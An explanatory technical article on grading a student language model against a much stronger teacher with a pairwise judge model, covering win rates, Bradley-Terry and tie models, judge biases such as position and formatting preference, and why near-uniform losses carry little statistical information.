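# Pairwise grading against a stronger teacher model: why nearly uniform losses make the signal unusable

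## How a judge model grades answers against a reference

In pairwise grading, a language model called the judge reads two answers to the same prompt and outputs which one is better. Developers use this method for open-ended work such as advice, explanation and creative writing, where there is no single correct answer to check against. Often one answer comes from the student, the model being tested or trained, and the other comes from the teacher, a much stronger model.

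Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a typical set-up. The student, a small open model called Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, produced eight answers to each prompt. A judge, the much larger open model Qwen3-235B, compared each one with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt. A win earned a reward of 1 and a loss earned 0, so when all eight answers lost, they all received the same reward.

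When GPT-4o's answer beats all eight of the student's, the developers can't tell which of the eight came closest. One answer may contain a single wrong date while another misreads the question entirely, yet both get a zero. Anyone who wanted to train the student on its best answer would have to pick one at random. Huang and colleagues write that where rewards are low, all eight answers often get zeros. Before training, the same student won only 5.57% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult user queries that comes with its own reference answers.

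### One comparison, step by step

Each comparison uses a prompt, a candidate answer from the student, and a reference. The reference is the answer that every candidate is compared with, or the model that supplies it; papers also call it an anchor, a baseline or an opponent. The easiest example to follow is the original Arena-Hard, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They built it from 500 queries that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote on which of two models answered better, and used an early version of GPT-4 as the reference.

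The judge receives the prompt, both answers, labelled A and B, and a page of instructions, which Li, Chiang and colleagues print in full in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. The judge must first write its own answer to the prompt. It then compares A and B with that answer and corrects any mistakes it finds. Next, it weighs how helpful, relevant and concise each one is and, where the prompt calls for it, how creative, then looks for missing information. It outputs its verdict last, as one of five labels from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better".

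One example asks for a folk tune in ABC notation, a system for writing melodies as plain text. The judge first wrote its own tune, then assessed the two models' answers. GPT-4's melody had two distinct parts, as folk tunes usually do, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's was a simple four-bar strain. The judge rated GPT-4's answer slightly better, which counts as a slight loss when GPT-3.5-Turbo is the student.

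Judges tend to favour an answer because it appears first or second, regardless of its quality, which researchers call position bias. To counter this, Arena-Hard runs every comparison twice with the answers swapped, so 500 prompts produce 1,000 verdicts per model. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) averages the judge's probability of a student win over the two orders, so an answer identical to the reference always scores exactly 0.5.

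Both fixes double the cost of grading. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, describes a cheaper fix for training, which is to keep the student's answer and the reference in the same order for every comparison on a given prompt. The bias then raises or lowers the scores of all the student's answers to that prompt equally, so it cancels when the training algorithm compares those answers with each other, though it would not cancel in a win rate.

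The judge's instructions can also bias the grading. The template that Huang and colleagues used always puts the student's answer first and notes that it "may need improvement", while it describes the other answer as a "high-quality reference". It adds that the student's answer can still be the better one, but the judge isn't grading blind, because it has read which answer is supposed to be good.

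### From verdict to number

The simplest scale has two values, win and loss, and adding a tie gives three. Five-level scales also record the margin. The judge in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports, names a preferred report and separately gives a strength of 0 for a tie, 1 for a slight advantage or 2 for a substantial one, which gives five levels in total. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) uses whole numbers from −2 to 2 for the same levels, and WildBench, a test of open-domain conversation, spreads them from −100 to 100.

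| Verdict on the student's answer | Whole-number code | WildBench score | Value in a win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear loss | −2 | −100 | 0 |
| Slight loss | −1 | −50 | 0 |
| Tie | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Slight win | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Clear win | 2 | 100 | 1 |

Most people report the win rate, which is the share of comparisons that the student wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares a model after reinforcement learning with its own earlier version. By majority vote of four judge models, the later version won 63.3% of the comparisons, tied 23.3% and lost 13.3%, so its win rate was 75% (63.3 plus half of 23.3). Human annotators judging similar pairs gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses, for a win rate of 71%. The two win rates are close even though the humans recorded far more ties, about 41%.

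The conversion also discards other information. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), where people vote on computer games that AI agents have built, a vote of "both bad" counts as half a win for each side, just as a tie between two good games does. The margin is also lost, since a narrow loss and a hopeless one both become zero, as the table shows.

Li and colleagues kept the five labels so that big losses would count more than small ones, and found that this helped to separate models. How much it helps depends on the judge. In their trials, Claude 3 Opus tended not to call any answer "significantly" better, while GPT-4 Turbo penalized errors that led to a wrong result. If a judge never uses the ends of a five-level scale, the scale has only three levels in practice.

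### What people do with the verdicts

The oldest use of this kind of grading is to rank models. Every model answers the same few hundred prompts, the judge compares each answer with the reference, and the average verdict determines each model's rank. On the first Arena-Hard leaderboard, in April 2024, the best version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.6% against the reference and the tiny Gemma 2B scored 3.0%.

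A plain win rate is fair only if everybody has met the same opposition. On Chatbot Arena they haven't, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains why averaging wins would mislead there: a win over a weak model would count as much as a win over a strong one. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives each competitor a single number for strength and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two strengths. The software finds the strengths that best fit all the recorded verdicts. Elo ratings, which come from chess, put the same idea on a more familiar scale:

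$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_b - R_a)/400}}$$

Here $R_a$ and $R_b$ are the two ratings. Equal ratings give a probability of one half. *GenAI Arena* (2024) gives the example of a model rated 1200 against one rated 1100, where the exponent is −100/400 and the stronger model should win about 64% of the time. The formula's predictions can be accurate in practice. Beam was rated about 1044 on its developers' in-house scale, on which another open model, GLM-5.2, is set at 1000. That predicted a 56.5% win rate against GLM-5.2, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3% of comparisons.

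With a single reference, Bradley-Terry changes very little because every model is compared with the same opponent. If the verdicts are plain wins, ties and losses, sorting by fitted strength gives the same order as sorting by win rate. Li and colleagues convert their fitted strengths back into win rates against the reference before publishing them. Bradley-Terry is more useful when there are several references, as in *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a Japanese–English translation benchmark where beating a strong reference raises a candidate's score more than beating a weak one.

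Verdicts can also help choose training data. In rejection sampling, developers draw several answers from a model, keep those that pass a test, and train on them. Beam's developers did this for tasks with very long inputs, keeping the highest-scoring answer to each task only if it also cleared a threshold. They scored answers with answer keys and checklists, but the test can also be a pairwise verdict, where an answer passes if it beats the reference.

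The judge can also choose among the student's own answers without any outside reference. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) used knockout tournaments to narrow eight answers to four, then two, then one. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared only the winning answer with the fixed references of Arena-Hard v2.

The third use is reinforcement learning, where the verdict becomes the reward. Most work on pairwise rewards for language models now uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. For each prompt, the student produces a group of answers (eight in Huang and colleagues' work), and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely, in proportion to their gap from the average, called the advantage. Huang and colleagues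 used wins and losses as rewards, while the Beam team used five levels, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured, on a scale from 0 to 1.

"Reference" also has a second, unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning. Training often includes a penalty that stops the student from drifting too far from a frozen copy of its earlier self, and papers call that copy the reference policy. It is clearer to call it the KL reference policy, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence that measures the drift, so that it isn't confused with the reference in a comparison.

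A ranking pools verdicts from hundreds of prompts, so two students with win rates of 3% and 5% can still end up in the right order if there are enough comparisons. Rejection sampling and GRPO work prompt by prompt, so they need the answers to one prompt to receive different verdicts. If all eight answers to a prompt lose, the verdicts give neither method a way to favor one answer over another.

### Why there is one reference, and why it is usually strong

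Instead of using a reference, a judge can compare every pair of models, but this takes many more comparisons. M models form M(M−1)/2 pairs, so doubling the number of models roughly quadruples the work. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried both methods with 22 models and 750 prompts. Comparing all pairs took 173,250 comparisons for each judge, while comparing all the models with one reference took 16,500.

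In reinforcement learning, the number of pairs grows the same way within each group of answers, at every training step. Eight answers make 28 pairs, or 56 calls to the judge if it sees both orders. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a shortcut that reduces this to 14 calls by using one randomly chosen answer as the reference for the others in its group. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared every pair, rewarding each answer with its average win rate against the rest of its group, and reports a much heavier computing load as a result.

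Even there, the researchers used GPT-4o as a fixed opponent to track progress over the run. A student compared only with itself always has an average win rate of one half, however much it improves, but its score against a fixed reference can rise. A fixed reference also makes it easier to add candidates later. In *JP-TL-Bench*, the old comparisons stay frozen, and a new candidate needs only its own matches against the references.

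Comparing A and B through a reference assumes that if A beats the reference and the reference beats B, then A would beat B. Judges sometimes break this rule, a problem that *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that the assumption fails on individual prompts but expect it to hold well enough on average over a whole benchmark. That seems reasonable for rankings, but training on single prompts doesn't have the benefit of this averaging.

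Most people who grade against a single reference choose a strong one, because the best available answer seems like the right standard. Li and colleagues chose "a strong baseline model" in 2024, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) used the same procedure with Gemini-2.5-Pro as the reference. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe this choice as common practice, but when they tested 22 references, the strongest model was the worst choice.

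Using a stronger model's answers as references is also convenient. Xu and colleagues would ideally have human experts write a near-perfect answer to every prompt, but that doesn't scale to a large training set. A stronger model can write the answers with only computing time. A team that has already fine-tuned its student on a teacher's answers can skip this step, because its training data pairs each prompt with an answer from the teacher.

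The choice of reference also depends on the goal of training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a deliberately modest reference, the model the student started from, because the comparison is only meant to show whether training has made the answers worse. If the goal is for the student to match the teacher, the teacher is the natural reference. Xu and colleagues argue that a good reference leaves more room to improve, because the student starts out worse than the reference and can overtake it, whereas a student that already beats a poor reference can only extend its lead. The Beam team found that references that were too easy left the reward saturated from the start of training.

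But the "good" references in the experiments by Xu and colleagues were the best of several answers sampled from the student's own starting model, so the student could have written each of them. A frontier model's answer may be beyond what the student can write.

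## Why a stronger teacher turns almost every verdict into a loss

A student can write decent answers and still lose almost every comparison with a strong teacher. In the Bradley-Terry model, the student's odds of winning fall tenfold for every 400 Elo points it trails the teacher. It wins about 24% of comparisons when it is 200 points behind, 9% at 400 points, and 1% at 800. By the same formula, the Llama student that won 5.57% of its comparisons on Arena-Hard v2 trailed the benchmark's reference by about 490 points. With a gap that large, nearly all verdicts are losses, which is called verdict collapse.

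Win rates are easier to calculate on the log-odds scale that Don-Yehiya and colleagues use, where one unit equals about 174 Elo points. A student that trails the teacher by $d$ units wins with probability $1/(1+e^{d})$, so a gap of 4 units (about 700 Elo points) gives a win rate of 1.8%.

### Why a tie option barely helps

Plain Bradley-Terry has no ties. Allowing them might seem to help, because a good answer that can't beat the teacher's could at least draw with it. The Rao-Kupper model, which extends Bradley-Terry to three verdicts, predicts how often that would happen. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) sets out its formulas. For a student that trails by $d$ units they become:

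$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+\kappa e^{d}} \qquad P(\text{loss}) = \frac{1}{1+\kappa e^{-d}}$$

The remaining probability goes to ties. There are none when the tie parameter $\kappa$ is 1, and they become more common as $\kappa$ increases. The table uses $\kappa = 2$, at which wins, ties and losses are equally likely between two equally strong models.

| Gap in Elo points | Gap in log-odds | Wins without ties | Wins | Ties | Losses |
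|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 24.0% | 13.7% | 25.1% | 61.3% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 9.1% | 4.8% | 11.9% | 83.3% |
| 695 | 4.00 | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.6% | 96.5% |
| 800 | 4.61 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

At large gaps in strength, ties disappear as fast as wins do because, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out, the tie parameter only shifts the Bradley-Terry curve by a constant. With $\kappa = 2$ the shift is 0.69 units, or 120 Elo points, so the student avoids a loss exactly as often as it would win, without ties, against a teacher 120 points weaker. A 120-point shift makes little difference when the teacher is 700 points ahead.

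A larger tie parameter doesn't change much either. *Reward Lightning* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a value of 5 to train a model that scores videos. At that value, equal models would tie two-thirds of the time, but a student 4 units behind would still lose 92% of its comparisons.

The Davidson model, an alternative to Rao-Kupper, predicts fewer losses because its tie rate falls more slowly as the gap grows. If its parameter is also set so that equal models win, tie and lose a third of the time each, a gap of 4 still gives 86.7% losses, with 11.7% ties and 1.6% wins. It isn't clear which model describes AI judges better. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) found that Rao-Kupper with a single tie parameter predicted wins between chatbots reasonably well but ties less accurately, so the tie column above is only a rough guide.

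### What makes the collapse sharper

Some of the student's wins come from noise in the judge, which may give different verdicts on the same pair. That noise can help rank the student's answers. Suppose one answer is nearly as good as the teacher's and another is hopeless. Over a hundred noisy verdicts, the better answer will win more often. A judge that always gave the same verdict on a pair would give both answers a hundred losses.

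Many judges nearly always repeat their verdicts at temperature 0, the setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models at this setting, 16 of them several times on the same pairs. On MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human labels, the average reliability was 0.94, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. The paper cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

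Majority voting has a similar effect. If an answer has a 24% chance of winning each verdict and the verdicts are independent, its chance of winning a majority of five is only 9%, the same drop that widening the gap by another 200 Elo points would cause. An answer with a 9% chance per verdict drops to 0.7%.

In practice the effect is probably weaker, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge for creative writing and found that taking eight votes instead of one raised its accuracy only from 57.5% to 59.2% on one test set and from 54.8% to 57.6% on another. Those gains may still be worth having, but the extra votes also leave a weak student with fewer wins.

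Some teams also require a win to hold in both presentation orders. If the student has a 24% chance in each order, and the two results are again independent, it would pass about 6% of the time. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia and colleagues use a similarly strict reward, giving an answer +1 if it beats the reference in every vote and −1 otherwise. They warn that an exceptionally strong reference can turn nearly all the rewards for a prompt into −1, even though their references are the student's own answers.

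A milder rule counts a split verdict, where the winner changes with the order of the answers, as a tie. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that this rule produced ties in 32.8% of comparisons when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning and a score on each criterion, the two orders agreed more often and ties fell to 12.5%. So a high tie rate under this rule shouldn't be read as a sign that the student is close to the teacher, because it may only mean that the judge is unstable.

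The milder rule can also discard correct verdicts. On LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better but the other looks appealing, the rule cut GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels from 73.4% to 62.3%.

### What an average win rate hides

A win rate of 10% could mean that the student has a one-in-ten chance on every prompt, or that it always wins on a tenth of the prompts and always loses on the rest. In the second case, the verdicts on each prompt are all the same.

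The average win rate can also make the gap look smaller than it is on many prompts. Imagine a student that equals the teacher on half the prompts and trails by 800 Elo points on the other half. It wins 50% of the first half and 1% of the second, or about 25% overall. Someone who saw only the 25% would infer a gap of about 190 points and expect a fair number of wins on all kinds of prompts, even though the student almost always loses on half of them.

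Real benchmarks are uneven too. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as the reference, it beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so differences between those models could appear only on the remaining third. Plotting win rates by prompt is therefore worthwhile before deciding that a teacher is too strong, because a student with a low average may still win sometimes on a useful set of prompts.

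### When the judge adds to the losses

Losses can come from a real difference in quality, but they can also occur because the judge favors incidental features of the teacher's answers, such as tidy formatting, extra length or a familiar style.

Formatting can have a very large effect on verdicts. Soumik built pairs of answers with the same content, one in markdown (headings, bullet points, bold type) and the other in plain prose, so that a fair judge would call a tie. He then subtracted the share of verdicts for plain prose from the share for markdown. The difference was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, a student that writes plain prose would have a win rate of 12% against a teacher that says the same things in markdown, which is equivalent to a gap of nearly 350 Elo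 points.

Markdown might be easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The difference is big, though the sample is small.

The evidence on length is more mixed. Soumik also compared answers with padded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but added no new facts. Llama (0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.24) leaned towards the padded versions, GPT-4o was neutral, and Claude leaned slightly towards the shorter answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 judges, which included all five of Soumik's. The correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 throughout.

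The two results probably differ because Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs, in which the answers differ in many ways besides length, while Soumik held the content nearly fixed. If so, padding matters most when the answers are otherwise close, which is when a student might have a chance of winning.

#### Judges from the teacher's family

A judge may also favor models from its own family, those the same developer built on similar lines. This is hard to measure, because a judge that often picks its own family's answers may be right to do so. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 judgments. No judge saw an answer it had written.

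Awuni and colleagues measured each judge's bias toward its own model family by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, and the other three judges gave them 54.4%. For Yi the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, so the two families had about the same bias. Across the four families, the same-family judge added between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. The more obvious method, checking whether each judge supports its own family more than the others, made Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair, but those scores mostly reflected which family wrote the best answers.

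*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same comparison and found lifts of 3.8 points for a Gemma judge and 2.6 points for a Llama judge. One possible cause is familiarity. Awuni and colleagues found that each word of text from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to the judge as words in other text. This difference statistically accounted for much of the effect, but that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it.

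After controls for quality, length and other factors, the effect was about 0.3 on the log-odds scale, or 50 Elo points. It would reduce a 9% win rate to about 7%, which is too small a drop to explain a collapse by itself.

If the teacher is also the judge, the problem is self-preference, though here too some of the apparent bias has another cause. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) measured how likely a judge was to vote for its own answer when that answer was worse than its rival's. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from a different model. On average, 89.6% of the supposed self-preference remained, so most of it came from the judge's difficulty with those questions.

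The amount of self-preference that remains varies by judge. On prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark, the same control reduced Gemma-2-9B's self-preference from 43.5 points to 22.9, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 37.6 to 4.9. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down when the two answers were equally good. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers.

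#### Judges trained on the wrong data

Developers often train a small, cheap judge on a large model's verdicts, and the judge can learn that model's preferences. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes judges made by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations. In comparisons between GPT-4 and other models, people chose GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time, while the trained judges chose it between 69% and 76% of the time, depending on their training data.

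A harder test paired answers that GPT-4 had written badly on purpose with better answers from other models. The judge trained on one set of GPT-4's verdicts picked the better answer only 18% of the time. A judge trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts about the same pairs did so 27% of the time, so the choice of model to supply the verdicts made a difference, but most of the failure had some other cause.

This bias can also help the student. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favor students trained on data those judges generated. A student fine-tuned on the teacher's answers may therefore be rated higher than it deserves when the teacher is also the judge.

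Judges can also go out of date. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to maths problems, then tested them on answers from stronger models. Accuracy fell by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the drop shows that the judges made more mistakes with strong answers, but not that they favoured the stronger model. Random mistakes would give a losing student a few extra wins.

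### Telling a real gap from a biased judge

The easiest way to test whether a judge is following position is to swap the order of the answers. If a judge picks the teacher 97% of the time in each order and its exceptions are random, only about 6% of pairs should change winner after a swap. Awuni and colleagues show that random inconsistency cannot push that figure above 50%, so anything higher means the judge is following position. Their Gemma judge changed its pick on 78.8% of pairs, which fits a judge that chooses the first answer 88% of the time. With that judge, a student whose answers always came second would lose 88% of its comparisons, however good those answers were.

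Comparing the teacher with itself tests the rest of the set-up. The teacher answers each prompt twice, one answer takes the student's place, and the grader compares the two as usual. Each side should win about half the time. If the answer in the student's place usually loses, the procedure has a fault, perhaps a template that praises the reference, like the one Huang and colleagues used.

A judge can pass this test without being good. In one part of *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), judging passed every check of this kind but failed both strict tests of usefulness. The test also can't detect a preference for the teacher's style, because both answers are written in that style.

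The judge can also compare several student answers with each other, all of which lost to the teacher on the same prompt, seeing each pair in both orders. If it picks the same answers in both orders, it can tell them apart, and the teacher is too strong a reference for that prompt. If its picks change with the order, either the answers are about equally good or the judge can't tell them apart, and replacing the teacher won't help much.

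Regrading the answers in plain text, using only pairs of similar length, tests whether length and formatting affect the verdicts. A large rise in the student's win rate suggests that presentation caused many of the losses. The remaining pairs may also be easier for the student, so it helps to compare their new verdicts with the earlier verdicts on the same pairs. Shortening the teacher's answers to match the student's is a bad shortcut because it removes content. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, each of the five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases.

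Regrading exactly the same answers with a judge from another model family can show whether family preference matters. A drop of a few points in the teacher's win rate would be consistent with the studies above. Agreement between the two judges is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may share a bias. For example, the four judges that strongly favored markdown came from Google, Anthropic and Meta.

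The remaining option is to ask people, who should see the answers in random order and without the models' names. Fifty comparisons are enough to expose a serious problem. If the judge reports that the student loses 97% of the time and people prefer the student's answer in 15 cases out of 50, the judge is wrong. A bias of the size Liu and colleagues found would take a few hundred comparisons to detect. People also disagree with each other. The two annotators whose labels Awuni and colleagues kept agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs.

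Raw agreement between people and the judge is misleading when nearly every verdict is a loss. If people call 48 of 50 comparisons a loss, a judge that always outputs "loss" will agree with them 96% of the time without reading the answers. Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, would be zero for that judge. Even on the more varied pairs in MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. It is better to include some pairs of student answers in the human-labeled sample, so that the judge has to tell good answers from bad ones to score well.

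## How much a verdict tells when one side nearly always wins

A loss to the teacher helps rank students, or one student's answers, only if a better answer would have been noticeably less likely to lose. The size of the problem depends on whether the judge always picks the better answer or sometimes makes mistakes.

### If the judge never makes mistakes

Suppose every answer to a prompt has a definite quality and the judge always picks the better one. A candidate then wins exactly when it is better than the reference, so two candidates get different verdicts only if the reference lies between them in quality. If the reference is better than both candidates, they both lose, however much they differ in quality.

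Eight answers form 28 pairs. A reference that is better than four answers and worse than the other four separates 4 × 4 = 16 of those pairs. A reference that loses to only one answer separates seven pairs, and a reference that beats all eight separates none.

With many candidates, the reference separates about $2x(1-x)$ of the pairs, where $x$ is the share of candidates better than the reference. This share peaks at one half, when the reference ranks exactly in the middle. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the same ceiling for verdicts without margins. They call a prompt informative for two models if the models receive different verdicts against the reference, so even an ideal reference makes a prompt informative for only about half of the pairs.

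A five-level scale can separate more pairs because it has more cut-offs. The cut-off between a slight loss and a clear loss lies below the teacher's answer, so comparisons with a strong teacher can still separate a slightly worse answer from a much worse one if the judge uses both labels. When every verdict is a clear loss, all the candidates fall below the lowest cut-off, so the verdicts don't distinguish between them.

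### If the judge is noisy

As the previous section explained, a noisy judge can separate two candidates that nearly always lose, but only over many verdicts. Fisher information shows how many verdicts this takes in the Bradley-Terry model. It measures how precisely one verdict lets us estimate the candidate's quality, $v$.

A verdict is more useful if the win probability $p$ changes quickly with quality, and less useful if verdicts vary a lot by chance. Fisher information is the square of the rate of change divided by the chance variation. On the log-odds scale, both the rate of change and the variation equal $p(1-p)$, so the result is simple:

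$$I(v) = \frac{(dp/dv)^2}{p(1-p)} = p(1-p)$$

The maximum is 0.25, at a win rate of 50%. When the win rate is close to 0%, a real improvement in the answers hardly changes it, so each verdict carries little information about quality. The last column of the table shows how many comparisons it takes to match the precision of one comparison with an equally strong reference.

| Reference's lead in Elo points | Candidate's win rate | Fisher information per verdict | Comparisons needed |
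|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 1 |
| 200 | 24.0% | 0.183 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 9.1% | 0.083 | 3.0 |
| 600 | 3.1% | 0.030 | 8.4 |
| 695 | 1.8% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 800 | 1.0% | 0.010 | 26 |

A reference 200 points ahead requires only about 40% more comparisons than an evenly matched one. Once the lead is large, each further 100 points raises the number of comparisons needed by nearly 80%.

The formula gives the same result for win rates of 2% and 98%, so a reference that always loses is as uninformative as one that always wins. This fits the Beam team's experience with references that were too easy.

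### Two students, two references

Suppose student A is better than student B by 0.4 log-odds, or about 70 Elo points. Against a reference midway between them, A wins 55% of its comparisons and B wins 45%. Against a teacher 4 log-odds above that midpoint, A wins 2.2% and B wins 1.5%.

The number of comparisons needed to tell them apart is proportional to the chance variation in their verdicts divided by the square of the difference between their win rates:

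$$n \propto \frac{p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

The formula gives about 50 verdicts for the midway reference and 710 for the teacher. Moving to the teacher shrinks the difference between the win rates from 10 percentage points to 0.7, a factor of 14. The variance also falls by a factor of 14, but the formula divides it by the square of the difference, so the number of verdicts needed still rises 14-fold.

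To have an 80% chance of detecting A's lead, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer would need about 310 comparisons per student with the midway reference and about 4,400 with the teacher, far more than the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.

The judge could also compare A with B directly. A would win 60% of the time, and about 160 comparisons would be enough. Comparing each student with even the ideal reference would take about 620 comparisons in total, because the verdicts on both students are noisy.

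### Why entropy understates the loss

Entropy is another way to describe lopsided verdicts. It measures how unpredictable an outcome is, in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If the possible verdicts have probabilities $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

An even split between wins, ties and losses has an entropy of 1.58 bits. In the previous section's tie model, a gap of 4 log-odds reduces that to 0.25 bits, because 96.5% of the verdicts are losses. Anyone who guessed "loss" every time would nearly always be right, so reading the verdict adds little information.

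Entropy falls by a factor of six here, while Fisher information falls by a factor of 14 in the version without ties. The two differ because entropy also includes the judge's noise. Suppose someone secretly picks student A or B at random and reveals only one win-or-loss verdict. With the midway reference, that verdict provides about 0.007 bits of information about which student was picked. With the teacher as the reference, it provides about 0.0005 bits, again 14 times less.

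High-entropy verdicts aren't necessarily useful. A judge that tosses a coin produces verdicts with the highest possible entropy, but they contain no information about quality. Xing (2026) makes this point about human evaluators in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*. Evaluators may split evenly because two answers are equally good or because they overlooked an important difference. In Xing's model, the Fisher information is $\beta^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the win rate and $\beta$ measures how strongly verdicts respond to real differences in quality. Halving $\beta$ reduces the information at a given win rate to a quarter.

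Judge models can have the same problem. If a judge nearly always picks the first answer and the developers average over both orders, every student will have a win rate close to 50%. The reference will look well matched, even though the verdicts contain almost no information about the answers.

### The same rule in exams and chess

Exam designers have long used this result. In the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty, through the same formula as Bradley-Terry, so the Fisher information from each question is also $p(1-p)$. A computerized adaptive test therefore gives harder questions to test-takers who are doing well and easier ones to those who are struggling. Grading a weak student model only against a very strong teacher model is like setting an exam in which every question is too hard.

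The Rasch model is so close to paired-comparison models that van der Linden and Eggen, in *An Empirical Bayesian Approach to Item Banking*, rewrote it as paired comparisons between test questions, with ties allowed. Tournament organizers also try to avoid one-sided matches. In the Swiss system, used in chess, players meet opponents with similar results so far. Glickman and Jensen (2005), in *Adaptive Paired Comparison Design*, calculate which pairings have the largest expected gain in information and choose those.

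In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) applied the idea to 564 geography essays, which 23 teachers and examiners compared in pairs. After three Swiss rounds, software paired essays of similar estimated quality to avoid comparisons with an obvious outcome, such as a very good essay against a very poor one. Whitehouse and Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean a ranking free of measurement error.

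That figure may be too high. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed in simulations that adaptive pairing inflates this reliability statistic, which can exceed 0.8 even when the verdicts are random. A likely reason is that the software picks opponents using a few early, unreliable verdicts, so it is less likely to collect evidence that contradicts them.

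Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, avoided this by using references with fixed scores from an earlier round of judging. Their method is also the closest to grading a student model. It compares a new essay with a reference from the middle of the range, estimates the essay's quality, and picks the next reference with the highest $p(1-p)$, normally the one closest in quality. It repeats these steps until the estimate is precise enough.

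In simulations, 20 comparisons per essay gave an average reliability of 0.93 with matched references and 0.77 with mostly random pairing. Random pairing reached only 0.88 after 37 comparisons. The simulated judges followed the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, so matching might help less with real judges. Matched references would probably have a larger advantage over a single very strong reference, because random pairing produces some close matches.

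However, the most closely matched pair isn't always the best choice. In *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) found that an entropy-based rule for choosing pairs recovered rankings best when noise was low or moderate. At the highest noise levels, a rule designed to spread the estimated qualities apart, relative to their uncertainty, did better.

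### When the formulas fail

All these calculations place every answer on a single quality scale, but judges' preferences may not fit on one. In an example from Xing, A narrowly beats both B and C, while B beats C by a wide margin. If C is the reference, B has a higher win rate than A, even though A beats B head to head. More comparisons with C would make this wrong ranking look more certain.

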